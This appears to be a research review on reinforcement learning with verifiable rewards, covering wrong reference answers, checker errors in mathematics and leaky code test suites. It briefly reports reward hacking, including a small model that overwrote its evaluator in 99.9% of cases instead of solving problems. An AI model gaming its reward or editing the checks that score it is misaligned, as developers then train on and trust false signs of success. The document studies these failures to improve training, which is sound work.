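# Wrong reference answers and spurious rewards in training language models with verifiable rewards

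## What is a verifiable reward, and what must be right for it to work?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a computer program scores a language model's answers during training. The model attempts a question, usually in mathematics or programming, and the program compares the final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, introduced the name. The method spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used it to turn a general language model into a strong solver of competition mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, it now underlies most open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

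Answer keys and tests contain errors. In 2025, researchers found that some models improved on mathematics benchmarks when the program assigned rewards at random. Why these facts matter depends on the details of the training procedure.

### From a question to a reward

Training starts from a pretrained model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-AI started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. A model like this already solves some problems some of the time, and RLVR depends on that because it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces.

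Suppose the question is "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20?" and the stored reference answer is 210. The model writes several responses, picking each token partly at random so that the responses differ. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question. Each response contains some working and then a final answer, which the prompt usually tells the model to put in a fixed place, such as a box. A program called the checker scores only the final answer. It extracts the answer, puts it into a standard form, and returns 1 if it matches the reference or 0 otherwise. If four responses end in 210, 210, 200 and 190, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

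For programming questions, a test suite replaces the reference answer, and the checker runs the model's code against it. *Tulu 3* extended the idea to instructions that a program can check the model has followed. Many recipes also add a small reward for format. DeepSeek-AI gave a format reward, weighted equally with the reward for correctness, when the model put its reasoning between designated tags.

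### From a reward to a change in the model

A common procedure for turning these rewards into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each response against the others sampled for the same question, and the result is that response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for a response with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push. Clipping limits how much one update can gain from changing a response's probability, and the original version also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

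For the four answers above, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. Other groups of four give other values:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
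| 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone success gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure gets a large negative one. When all four responses get the same reward, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The model learns nothing from such a group, whether it always succeeds or always fails. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains with DAPO, states in its objective that each group must contain at least one response that matches the reference and at least one that does not.

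GRPO compares responses within a group, so an error in the reward does damage only if it changes how the responses compare. If the reference answer is wrong and no response matches it, all four responses get zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a response gets the same advantage. If a response makes a mistake halfway through and still ends in 210, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest.

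### The contrast with learned rewards

The older way to get a reward is to learn one from preferences. A judge, originally a person, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such pairs and train a second network, the reward model, to score the chosen response above the rejected one. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The judge can now be a model too. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI had one of its earlier models judge each pair four times, and it ended up with 66,000 pairs.

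A reward model only approximates the judgments it learned from. A language model trained against it for long enough tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI reports seeing this in large-scale training, and gives it as a reason for not using learned reward models on mathematics, code and logic. It had no alternative for general conversation, but it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

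Verifiable rewards seemed to remove both the need for a rater and the opportunity to exploit the reward. Someone had to write each reference answer only once, and the checker could then score any number of responses against it with little compute. A model also couldn't exploit a rater's preferences, because an equality test only checks whether the answers match. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey which held that RLVR nearly eliminates reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, and another paper that called exact matching unhackable. *Tulu 3* also found that adding a reward model's scores to the checker's made the results noisier than using the checker alone.

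The difference lies entirely in where the reward comes from. *DeepSeekMath* first used GRPO with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* ran RLVR with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network to estimate the baseline that GRPO gets from the group average. Neither algorithm can distinguish a deserved reward of 1 from an undeserved one. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. DeepSeek-AI concluded that progress depended less on large-scale human annotation than on hard questions, computing power and "a reliable verifier". The main assumption is therefore that the checker and its answer key are reliable.

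### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards. A false negative is a correct response that it fails to reward. Both change the comparison within a group. If the checker rejects the second "210" in the example because it ends in a full stop, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, and that correct response gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of +1. If the checker instead accepts 200, the wrong response gets +0.58, and the advantage of each of the two correct responses falls from +1 to +0.58.

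"Correct" here refers only to the final answer, which is one possible definition. Gupta and Joshi note that if the reward is meant to reflect sound reasoning, a right answer reached by bad steps is also a false positive.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish the average reward given by the checker in use from the average reward a perfect checker would give. Training optimizes the first. They could measure both because they trained on decimal addition and subtraction, where a perfect checker is easy to write. For most tasks, no perfect checker is available. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that what can be observed during RLVR is, in general, insufficient to detect wrongly accepted answers, which are logged with the same reward of 1 as correct ones. Their remedy requires audits, done outside the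 training run, of whether responses are really correct.

Egashira and colleagues also separate random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur at a fixed rate whatever the response contains, so a model cannot learn to cause them. Systematic errors depend on something in the question or the response, such as a keyword or the format of the answer, so a model can learn to produce the keyword or avoid the format.

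### Where the errors come from

The stored reference may be wrong, or it may be incomplete, which is harder to notice. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a mathematics dataset and found questions with several valid answers where the key held only one, so a model that gave another valid answer was marked wrong. They consider reference errors harder to fix than checker errors, because a faulty checker is often an engineering problem, while a very large collection of annotations is hard to repair.

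Next, the checker must extract the model's answer and compare it with the reference, and both steps can fail. While building its evaluation, the *Tulu 3* team found that models often ignored the requested answer format. Looking for the answer in three places rather than one sometimes raised reported scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested the comparison step by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two settings of the same library, Hugging Face's math-verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of reference answers and rewrites. In that library's default setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and a trailing full stop or newline was enough to make it reject a correct answer.

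Her audit also found a false positive. One checker allowed a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, which is sensible for decimals but meant that it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer on which it returned a verdict when the reference was 10,000 or more. The audit's percentages don't measure error rates in training, because models do not write all of the rewrites equally often and Xin trained no model. The audit shows that different checker configurations give different rewards for the same answer, and Xin notes that papers almost never report which one they used.

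For code, the weak point is the test suite. Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list may pass every test but fail on a list of negative numbers. Egashira and colleagues list incomplete tests among the common causes of false positives. Tests that are too strict or broken can also reject correct programs.

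Finally, the model may have access to the code that scores it. If the model's code can write to the files that hold the tests or the scoring script, it can change them. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on Phi-4-mini, a small model, in which the training set-up let the model overwrite the evaluator. The model ended up exploiting this weakness in 99.9% of cases and genuinely solving 1.2% of the problems. The answer key was not at fault, so improving it would not have helped.

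### Two questions

Wrong reference answers might only slow a model's training, since a wrong answer that no response matches gives no signal. They might also leave the model permanently worse, if the wrong answer is one the model is already inclined to give. Published results are mixed. Several experiments with randomly flipped rewards found only modest losses, but Zhu and Kang, who used wrong references that resembled a model's own mistakes, call the effect "destructive" in their title.

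We must also ask whether the checker's signal causes the improvement credited to it. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This comparison cannot establish that the checker's signal caused the gain, because training changes other things at the same time. The model may learn to put its answer where the checker looks for it, or to favour a style of working that it already had. The test questions may also have been in its pretraining data.

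To test how much the checker contributes to a model's gain, one can spoil the reward and keep everything else in training the same. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses three spoiled versions: a random reward that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, an inverted reward that gives 1 only to wrong answers, and an incorrect-label reward that gives 1 for matching the wrong answer the model produced most often. Rewards like these, with little, no or negative relation to correctness, are called spurious rewards. If a model gains as much from a random reward as from an accurate checker, the gain did not depend on the checker's signal. If it gains less, the difference between the two runs measures the checker's contribution much better than the whole rise from the starting score does.

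## How often are the answers in mathematics training sets wrong?

Few training datasets have a measured error rate. Most careful counts are of test sets, which are smaller and get more scrutiny. The error rates range from under 1% of questions in a set of high-school problems to 42% in a set written by expert mathematicians, and these rates include badly written questions as well as wrong answers. The program that checks a model's answer against the reference answer also makes errors, and in mathematics it seems to reject roughly one correct answer in ten.

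### Where the answers come from

Competition problems usually have an official answer somewhere, so most of the risk is in copying it incorrectly. *HARP* (2024) collected 6,574 problems from American contests held between 1950 and 2024. They came from the wiki of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online community for competition mathematics. The team took each answer from the boxed part of the solutions, removed any problem whose solutions gave different answers, and corrected wrongly transcribed answer choices.

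Forum posts are riskier because anyone can post a solution. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a set of olympiad problems, selected posts on the AoPS forum that had a hidden "solution" tag or a boxed answer, assuming that these were more likely to be accurate. GPT-4 then put the solutions into a standard format. *SABER-Math* (2026) warns that problems and solutions taken from the forum may be incomplete, noisy or mixed up with unrelated discussion. It added official competition PDFs, which had to be converted with character-recognition software and a language model, and each step can introduce new mistakes.

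Textbook exercises often lack checkable solutions. *DOoM* (2025), a benchmark of Russian mathematics and physics problems, dropped a large problem book in mathematical analysis for this reason. It used school textbooks and olympiad archives instead, which often had official or community-checked answers.

Language models also supply answers. They may write a problem and its solution together, or vote on the answer when the original is missing or doubtful.

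Training sets mix all of these sources. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes NuminaMath, a collection of roughly 860,000 problems that many later datasets reuse. Its largest parts are about 275,000 problems from Chinese school exams, 150,000 olympiad problems, and 150,000 synthetic school-level problems from a set called Orca-Math. Another 30,000 come from the AoPS forum. NuminaMath has no separate field for the final answer, so anyone who wants an answer key must extract it from the written solutions. Albalak and colleagues also found many duplicates and incomplete solutions.

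Big-Math combines most of NuminaMath with HARP, Omni-MATH and MATH, and cuts 643,374 problems to 251,122. It drops NuminaMath solutions that don't have exactly one boxed answer, and removes multiple-choice, yes/no, multi-part and proof questions. A model then rewrote some 47,000 of the multiple-choice questions as open ones. The paper reports precision and recall above 90% from manual checks of these filters, but those figures measure how well a filter identifies, say, a multiple-choice question, not how many of the stored answers are right.

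Albalak and colleagues couldn't feasibly check every answer by hand, so they kept a problem if any attempt by a language model matched the stored answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, attempted each problem 64 times, and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B made five to eight attempts at a pre-filtered subset. The researchers didn't apply this test to HARP, Omni-MATH, MATH and GSM8K (a set of school word problems) because these came with separate answers. They acknowledge that the test can keep a wrong answer that reflects a common mistake, and that it probably discards correct answers to the hardest problems.

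He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, relied on models even more. They started from 2.87 million raw questions, mostly discussions on the website Math StackExchange, and had GPT-4o rewrite the conversational ones as questions with a single answer. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each remaining question three times. The team kept a question only if all three answers were identical and matched the source's answer, when the source gave one. For questions without a source answer, the reference answer is the one DeepSeek-R1 gave all three times. About 95,000 questions passed, and the team added 8,000 from another dataset.

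Filters based on model agreement keep wrong references that match mistakes models often make, and these are the ones that can reward wrong responses in training. The filters do remove wrong references that no model ever produces, but under GRPO those would have given no signal anyway, so removing them mainly saves computing time. Requiring three identical answers is much stricter than requiring one match in 64 attempts, but it still keeps wrong references that match mistakes DeepSeek-R1 makes consistently.

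A question can also contain an error even when its solutions agree. The sample question printed in the DeepMath paper says that a vector field is undefined at (0,1), but the field's denominator, $(x-1)^2+y^2$, is zero at (1,0). All three DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the same answer, so the question passed.

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of the same name, collected problems from the web and competition sites, partly by scraping and partly by hand. To make answers easier to check, it used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asks for $a+b+c$. The resulting dataset, DAPO-Math-17k, has 17,000 questions, and *Prune as You Generate* (2026) describes it as commonly used for RLVR. This rewriting can make a question ambiguous. For example, $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$ and $(6+\sqrt{20})/4$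 are the same number, but the sums are 10 and 30, so the new question has a single answer only if it also asks for the simplest form.

DeepScaleR, another common training set, avoids the problem through its choice of questions. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set consists of questions with simple answers, such as plain numbers.

### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a wrong answer. One question in SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, describes 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, gives totals of 28 cookies and 86 candies, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The stored answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found this error while auditing fifteen benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

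A key can also be incomplete, holding only one of several valid answers. One example problem in the Big-Math paper asks for the sum $\frac{1}{2!}+\frac{2}{3!}+\dots+\frac{n}{(n+1)!}$ and its limit as $n$ grows. The sum is $1-\frac{1}{(n+1)!}$ and the limit is 1, but the key stores only 1. A model that puts both results in its final box has fully answered the question, but a strict comparison with 1 would mark it wrong. Zhu and Kang found incomplete keys while collecting answers they took to be wrong, 16.4% of which proved right on closer checking. They had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to a question and told the grading model to accept any one of them.

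Some questions are ill-posed, so no answer can be right. Vendrow and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which ten stalls hold 20 cows each. The owner buys 40 more and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls", and the question asks how many cows are in eight of the stalls. A model can answer only by guessing which stall count the writer meant. The paper also describes a high-school question about a curve "given parametrically by the equations" that leaves out the equations.

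The last fault is damage in conversion, where a processing step spoils a correct answer. Xu and colleagues show a stored answer of 60°42′ in which the code for the degree sign had turned into the word "circ". A checker rejected a model's answer that had the degree sign in the right place. Albalak and colleagues found two problems in Omni-MATH whose stored solution was a sentence saying that the problem didn't contain a solution, even though professional annotators had worked on that set. That sentence was probably left over from an automated extraction step.

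### What audits have found

Two teams audited GSM8K, a useful case because people wrote its questions and almost every answer is a plain number. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) examined questions where one strong model, OpenAI's o3, disagreed with the answer key.

| Test set | Questions audited | Wrong answers | Faulty questions | Total |
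|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Vendrow and colleagues) | 300 | 1 | 26 | 9.0% |
| GSM8K (*KisMATH*) | 1,000 | 11 | 9 | 2.0% |
| SVAMP (Vendrow and colleagues) | 300 | 3 | 27 | 10.0% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics (Vendrow and colleagues) | 270 | 0 | 2 | 0.7% |

The two GSM8K audits roughly agree about wrong answers, at 0.3% and 1.1%. They differ on faulty questions, at 8.7% and 0.9%, and the method probably explains much of this. A strong model will often guess the intended reading of an ambiguous question and so agree with the key, which means that nobody looks at it again. If several models attempt the question, it is more likely that one of them will trip and send it to a human. Vendrow and colleagues also removed anything that allowed several plausible readings. (Their introduction puts the GSM8K error rate at 5%, but the counts in their own table come to 9%.)

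Both audits can give only a lower bound on the number of wrong answers, because neither catches a wrong answer in the key if every model gives the same answer. For their cleaned versions, Vendrow and colleagues kept 274 of their 300 GSM8K questions and corrected the one wrong answer, and the *KisMATH* team kept 991 of 1,000 and corrected 11 answers.

These rates are hard to apply to training sets, where the problems are harder and the sources messier. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on training a model for science and mathematics questions, describes one attempt to check a training set. The team noticed wrong and inconsistent answer keys before training and had a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempt every question. One attempt matched the key for about 80% of the questions, and four more attempts at the rest matched it for another 8%. The remaining 12% includes both wrong keys and questions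 that were too hard for the model, and this method doesn't separate them. It also accepts any question where one of the four later attempts happens to match a wrong key.

Problems written by experts also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with support from OpenAI, to test models on problems that take researchers hours or days. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of problems. The wiki systems-analysis.ru breaks this down as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of the original 350.

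The update also changed problem statements, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%. Still, 42% is several times the rate in GSM8K, even though experts had written and vetted the problems. One likely reason is their difficulty. Thousands of readers and models can notice a wrong key to a school word problem, but very few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days. A mismatch with the key is also easier to mistake for the model's error when the problem is this hard. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI mathematical ability, but it doesn't specify how much of the increase came from the corrections. RLVR developers want hard problems because a strong model learns little from easy ones, but the FrontierMath experience suggests that answer keys are least reliable for these problems.

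### When the checker is at fault

Even when the reference answer is correct, the comparison between it and a model's answer can be wrong. Xu and colleagues measured these errors by having a 7-billion-parameter model answer each Big-Math problem four times. They kept the 226,000 responses that put an answer in the required box but were rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Two language models then judged each response against the reference answer and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The team reviewed 200 of those by hand and confirmed 199.

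Of the responses that the checker rejected, 38.5% were correct. The paper's abstract says that over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives, which is easy to misread as the false-negative rate. That rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejected, and it is much lower. Four answers to each of 251,000 problems make about a million responses, of which the checker rejected 226,000, so it accepted at most 780,000. If all of those were correct, it rejected 87,000 of about 867,000 correct responses, or 10%. The true rate is probably a little higher, because some responses had no boxed answer and were neither accepted nor counted as rejected.

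Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and accepted no wrong ones. In another study, rule-based checkers recognized 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, where answers are more often words, they recognized 35% to 58% of correct answers.

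The failures in Xin's audit of rewritten reference answers had different causes in each checker.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures), fractions against decimals (32%) |
| Cascade of exact, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Crashes and timeouts (all failures) |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
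| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The cascade accepted every rewrite that it could process, so its failures need a different fix from wrong comparisons. Hugging Face had reported that a standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write formulas. Xin's finding about spaces and punctuation corrects that explanation, because most of the failures that she found in math-verify can be fixed without parsing any mathematics. Because 2,000 of her 4,990 answers were synthetic, she repeated the test on answers from real datasets alone, and acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

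### Why checkers mostly err by rejecting

A correct answer can take many forms, and the checker produces a false negative when its rules don't cover the one used. Xu and colleagues collected equivalent pairs that were rejected, such as $(-\infty,-5)$ against $k<-5$, $10^3$ against 1000, "1,3" against "1 and 3", and the same list of points in a different order. Answers containing ordinary words were the largest category.

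A false positive occurs when a wrong answer matches the reference after the checker has normalized both. This rarely happens by chance when the reference is a value such as 841 or $2\sqrt{3}$, but it becomes likely when there are few possible answers. Albalak and colleagues therefore removed multiple-choice questions, where a guess succeeds 25% to 50% of the time. DeepMath-103K still contains some true/false and multiple-choice questions, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The other cause of false positives is loose matching rules, as in the cascade that accepted 10,001 for 10,000.

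When a verifier rejects correct answers, the model learns from fewer questions. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 5,000 difficult Big-Math questions, sampling eight responses per question. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight responses wrong for about half the questions, while the language-model judges did so for only 35%. The model had solved the questions that make up this difference at least once, but learned nothing from them.

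Their remedy, TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks each rejected response, which added 6% overhead to training. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from a test the team had built from answers that are hard to check, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three tests, the changes were +1.0, −1.2 and +0.8 points. With a second starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they were +1.0, +4.8 and −1.0. Correcting false negatives clearly helped on questions like those the checker had been misjudging, but there is little evidence of a wider gain. TinyV never rechecks accepted responses, so it can't catch false positives and may add some.

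### Which faults an audit cannot separate

When a response and a reference answer disagree, the response may be wrong, the reference may be wrong or incomplete, the question may be ambiguous, or the checker may have failed. Every audit has to assume that some of these are sound in order to test the others. Xin treats the reference answers as true, so her method can't detect a wrong one. Xu and colleagues showed their judges the reference answers, and noticed only three questions where the reference was wrong. A checker with a measured precision of 99% can therefore still reward wrong responses, because a wrong response that matches a wrong reference is counted as correct.

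Audits based on model agreement can expose a wrong reference answer, but only if the models are right and the answers are compared properly. When Albalak and colleagues rewrote their multiple-choice questions, they dropped a question if neither Llama model reached the rewritten answer, because they couldn't tell whether the models or the answer was wrong.

Some disagreements over whether an answer is correct can't be settled by facts, because they depend on who decides what counts as an answer. Xu and colleagues list a case where the reference answer is 1.27% and the model wrote 1.3%. They count the model's answer as correct but wrongly rejected, though a teacher who wanted two decimal places would also reject it.

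## How often do code tests reward the wrong program?

Many programs can solve the same problem, so graders use a test suite instead of a stored answer. Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but code tests often accept wrong programs. Researchers judged 60% of passing programs wrong in one widely used training set and about a quarter wrong in another. Tests taken from real software projects also reject many correct programs, and limited evidence suggests that these rejections harm training more than accepting wrong programs does.

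### A test suite is a partial answer key

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True for leap years and False for other years, and the model writes this:

```python
def leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The test suite has three cases: 2024 should give True, 2023 should give False, and 2000 should give True. The function passes all three and gets a reward of 1, but it is wrong because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The test on 2000 checks a century year but misses the error, because 2000 is a leap year and the function correctly returns True. A test on 1900 would have caught the error, because the function returns True when it should return False.

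A test suite that misses cases can also contain tests that are too strict. Suppose another test passes the text "2024" to the function and expects an error with the message "year must be an integer". The task description doesn't mention text inputs or error messages. A correct function still fails this test if it raises an error with different wording, or if it converts the text to a number and returns True.

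Other checkable tasks have similar problems. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in the stored answers to database questions and note that a proof checker can't confirm that a formal statement matches the original problem.

### What stronger tests revealed

HumanEval and MBPP are early sets of short Python exercises with handwritten tests. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, largely by altering existing inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the larger suite lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. They also report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. Test generators usually run a reference solution to get the expected outputs, so a wrong solution produces wrong tests.

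Training sets for harder problems come mostly from programming contests, whose websites judge programs on private tests and publish few of them in full. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which described the CodeContests dataset, estimated that the tests its team could collect had a false-positive rate of 62%. The team made more tests by altering existing inputs and removed problems with poor coverage, which cut the rate to 4%. However, the team applied the coverage filter only to the validation and test problems, so the 4% may not hold for the training problems.

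*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, another large contest dataset, are wrong. For CodeContests, it reports that 46% of passing programs are correct in principle but too slow to pass the human-written tests. Such programs count as wrong in a contest, because the problem sets a time limit. The 46% is consistent with the 4% if the 4% leaves out slow programs.

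Random tests often miss slow programs. In one example from the paper, the program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the program finishes quickly. On a tree that is one long chain, the depth is about as large as the number of nodes, and the program runs out of time. To find such cases, the team asked a language model to describe plausible flawed programs and then write code that generates inputs on which they fail. Averaged over problems, the resulting tests raised precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, by about 11 percentage points over existing tests.

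New tests can introduce their own errors. A problem statement might specify that the input graph has no cycles, but a generator that alters old inputs at random can easily add one. Correct programs may then crash or give an output that doesn't match. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that invalid tests like this were one of the main causes of wrong verdicts in CodeContests. In their system, one language model writes a program that generates inputs, and another writes a program that checks each input against the rules in the problem statement. On 1.72 million contest submissions with known results, they found the new tests significantly more accurate than the old ones.

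*CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that the original CodeContests tests reject 81.5% of wrong programs. The paper's own tests reject 90.9%, but they accept only 89.4% of correct programs. It also found that larger sets of tests generated with the CodeContests+ method rejected more wrong programs but also more correct ones.

The effect of a test suite's errors on training depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for hard problems, 20 of them are correct, and the suite rejects 81.5% of wrong programs. Even if all 20 correct programs pass, about 15 of the 80 wrong ones pass too, so about 43% of the rewarded programs are wrong. The same suite would do much less damage with a model that solved most of the problems.

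Official contest tests miss some wrong programs too. According to *Codehacks* (2025), Codeforces lets competitors look for inputs that break other people's accepted programs, and its dataset collects the inputs that succeed.

### Tests borrowed from real projects

Coding agents, models that edit files and run commands, train on larger tasks taken from software repositories. A typical task combines a bug report or feature request (the issue) with the tests that the project's developers added when they resolved it. The agent sees the issue but not the tests. Before including a task, dataset builders usually confirm that the developers' fix passes the tests and that the original code fails them. This check shows that one correct fix can earn the reward, but other correct fixes may fail the tests.

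OpenAI audited two test sets built this way. The first was SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks it published in 2024 after people had screened them, partly to remove tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower because the auditors chose difficult tasks, but those 82 alone make up 16% of it. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, were broken.

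OpenAI has an interest in these results, because the benchmarks rank its models and its models' failures can be blamed on broken tasks. But the estimate doesn't look inflated, since the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks (Rajan 2026, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*). Both benchmarks are for testing models rather than training them, and they got more human attention than most training data does.

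*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited the training set SWE-Gym. Language models from two companies compared every requirement in the tests with the issue and flagged any that might reject a correct fix. For each flagged requirement, a model wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix on that point, and the team ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed if a fix that the models considered reasonable failed, as happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). Two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts and agreed that 33 demanded something that neither the issue nor the code determined. The true rate may therefore be somewhat below 55%.

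One flawed task comes from pandas, a data-analysis library for Python. The issue asks for a warning when someone uses a feature that the developers plan to remove. It doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one GRPO group of eight responses, all eight added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because their wording was different. Training therefore pushed the model towards reproducing a sentence it could only guess or remember.

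These faults were most common in tasks that looked hardest. Among the original tasks the team sampled for training, 74% of those the starting model never solved in eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The team tried to repair flawed tasks by stating the missing requirement in the issue. In one case, adding one sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven out of eight.

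SWE-Gym's tests also accept wrong fixes. The team collected 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests and judged 26.1% of them wrong, in each case by running a script that exposed the fault. One ignored an option that the function was supposed to respect, and no existing test used that option. The 26.1% is a conservative estimate, because the method detects only fixes that break something that worked before.

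Rajan measured false positives by having language models try to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and a stronger one on more than half. The 22.4% comes from the November 2026 revision, which excludes passing fixes that were the developers' own, because the first model had sometimes returned those. Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5% from an earlier version. These rates measure the share of tasks where a deliberate search finds a wrong fix that passes, so they don't show how often ordinary training rewards a wrong program.

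Rajan also examined attempts that another team had used to train a coding agent. That team did not use reinforcement learning, but it kept only attempts that passed the tests. Language models reviewed the attempts Rajan examined and labeled between 6% and 11% of them wrong, depending on the model. No person checked these labels.

### What leaky tests do to training

Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether missing test cases harm a model during training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design, the main comparison and the size of difference that would matter before collecting the results. Zhang used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model from Alibaba, on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One copy's reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from the extra tests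 in MBPP+, the EvalPlus version, about 105 per task. Zhang ran this comparison with five random seeds, then used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 problems that neither had trained on.

The copy trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On the new problems it finished 0.20 points behind the other copy, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. The whole interval was well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

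The extra reward came almost entirely from responses that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These made up 8.82% of responses from the copy trained on the original tests. Another 49.97% of its responses passed both sets, close to the 50.42% of the other copy's responses that passed the extra tests, so the two models were about equally good at the training tasks.

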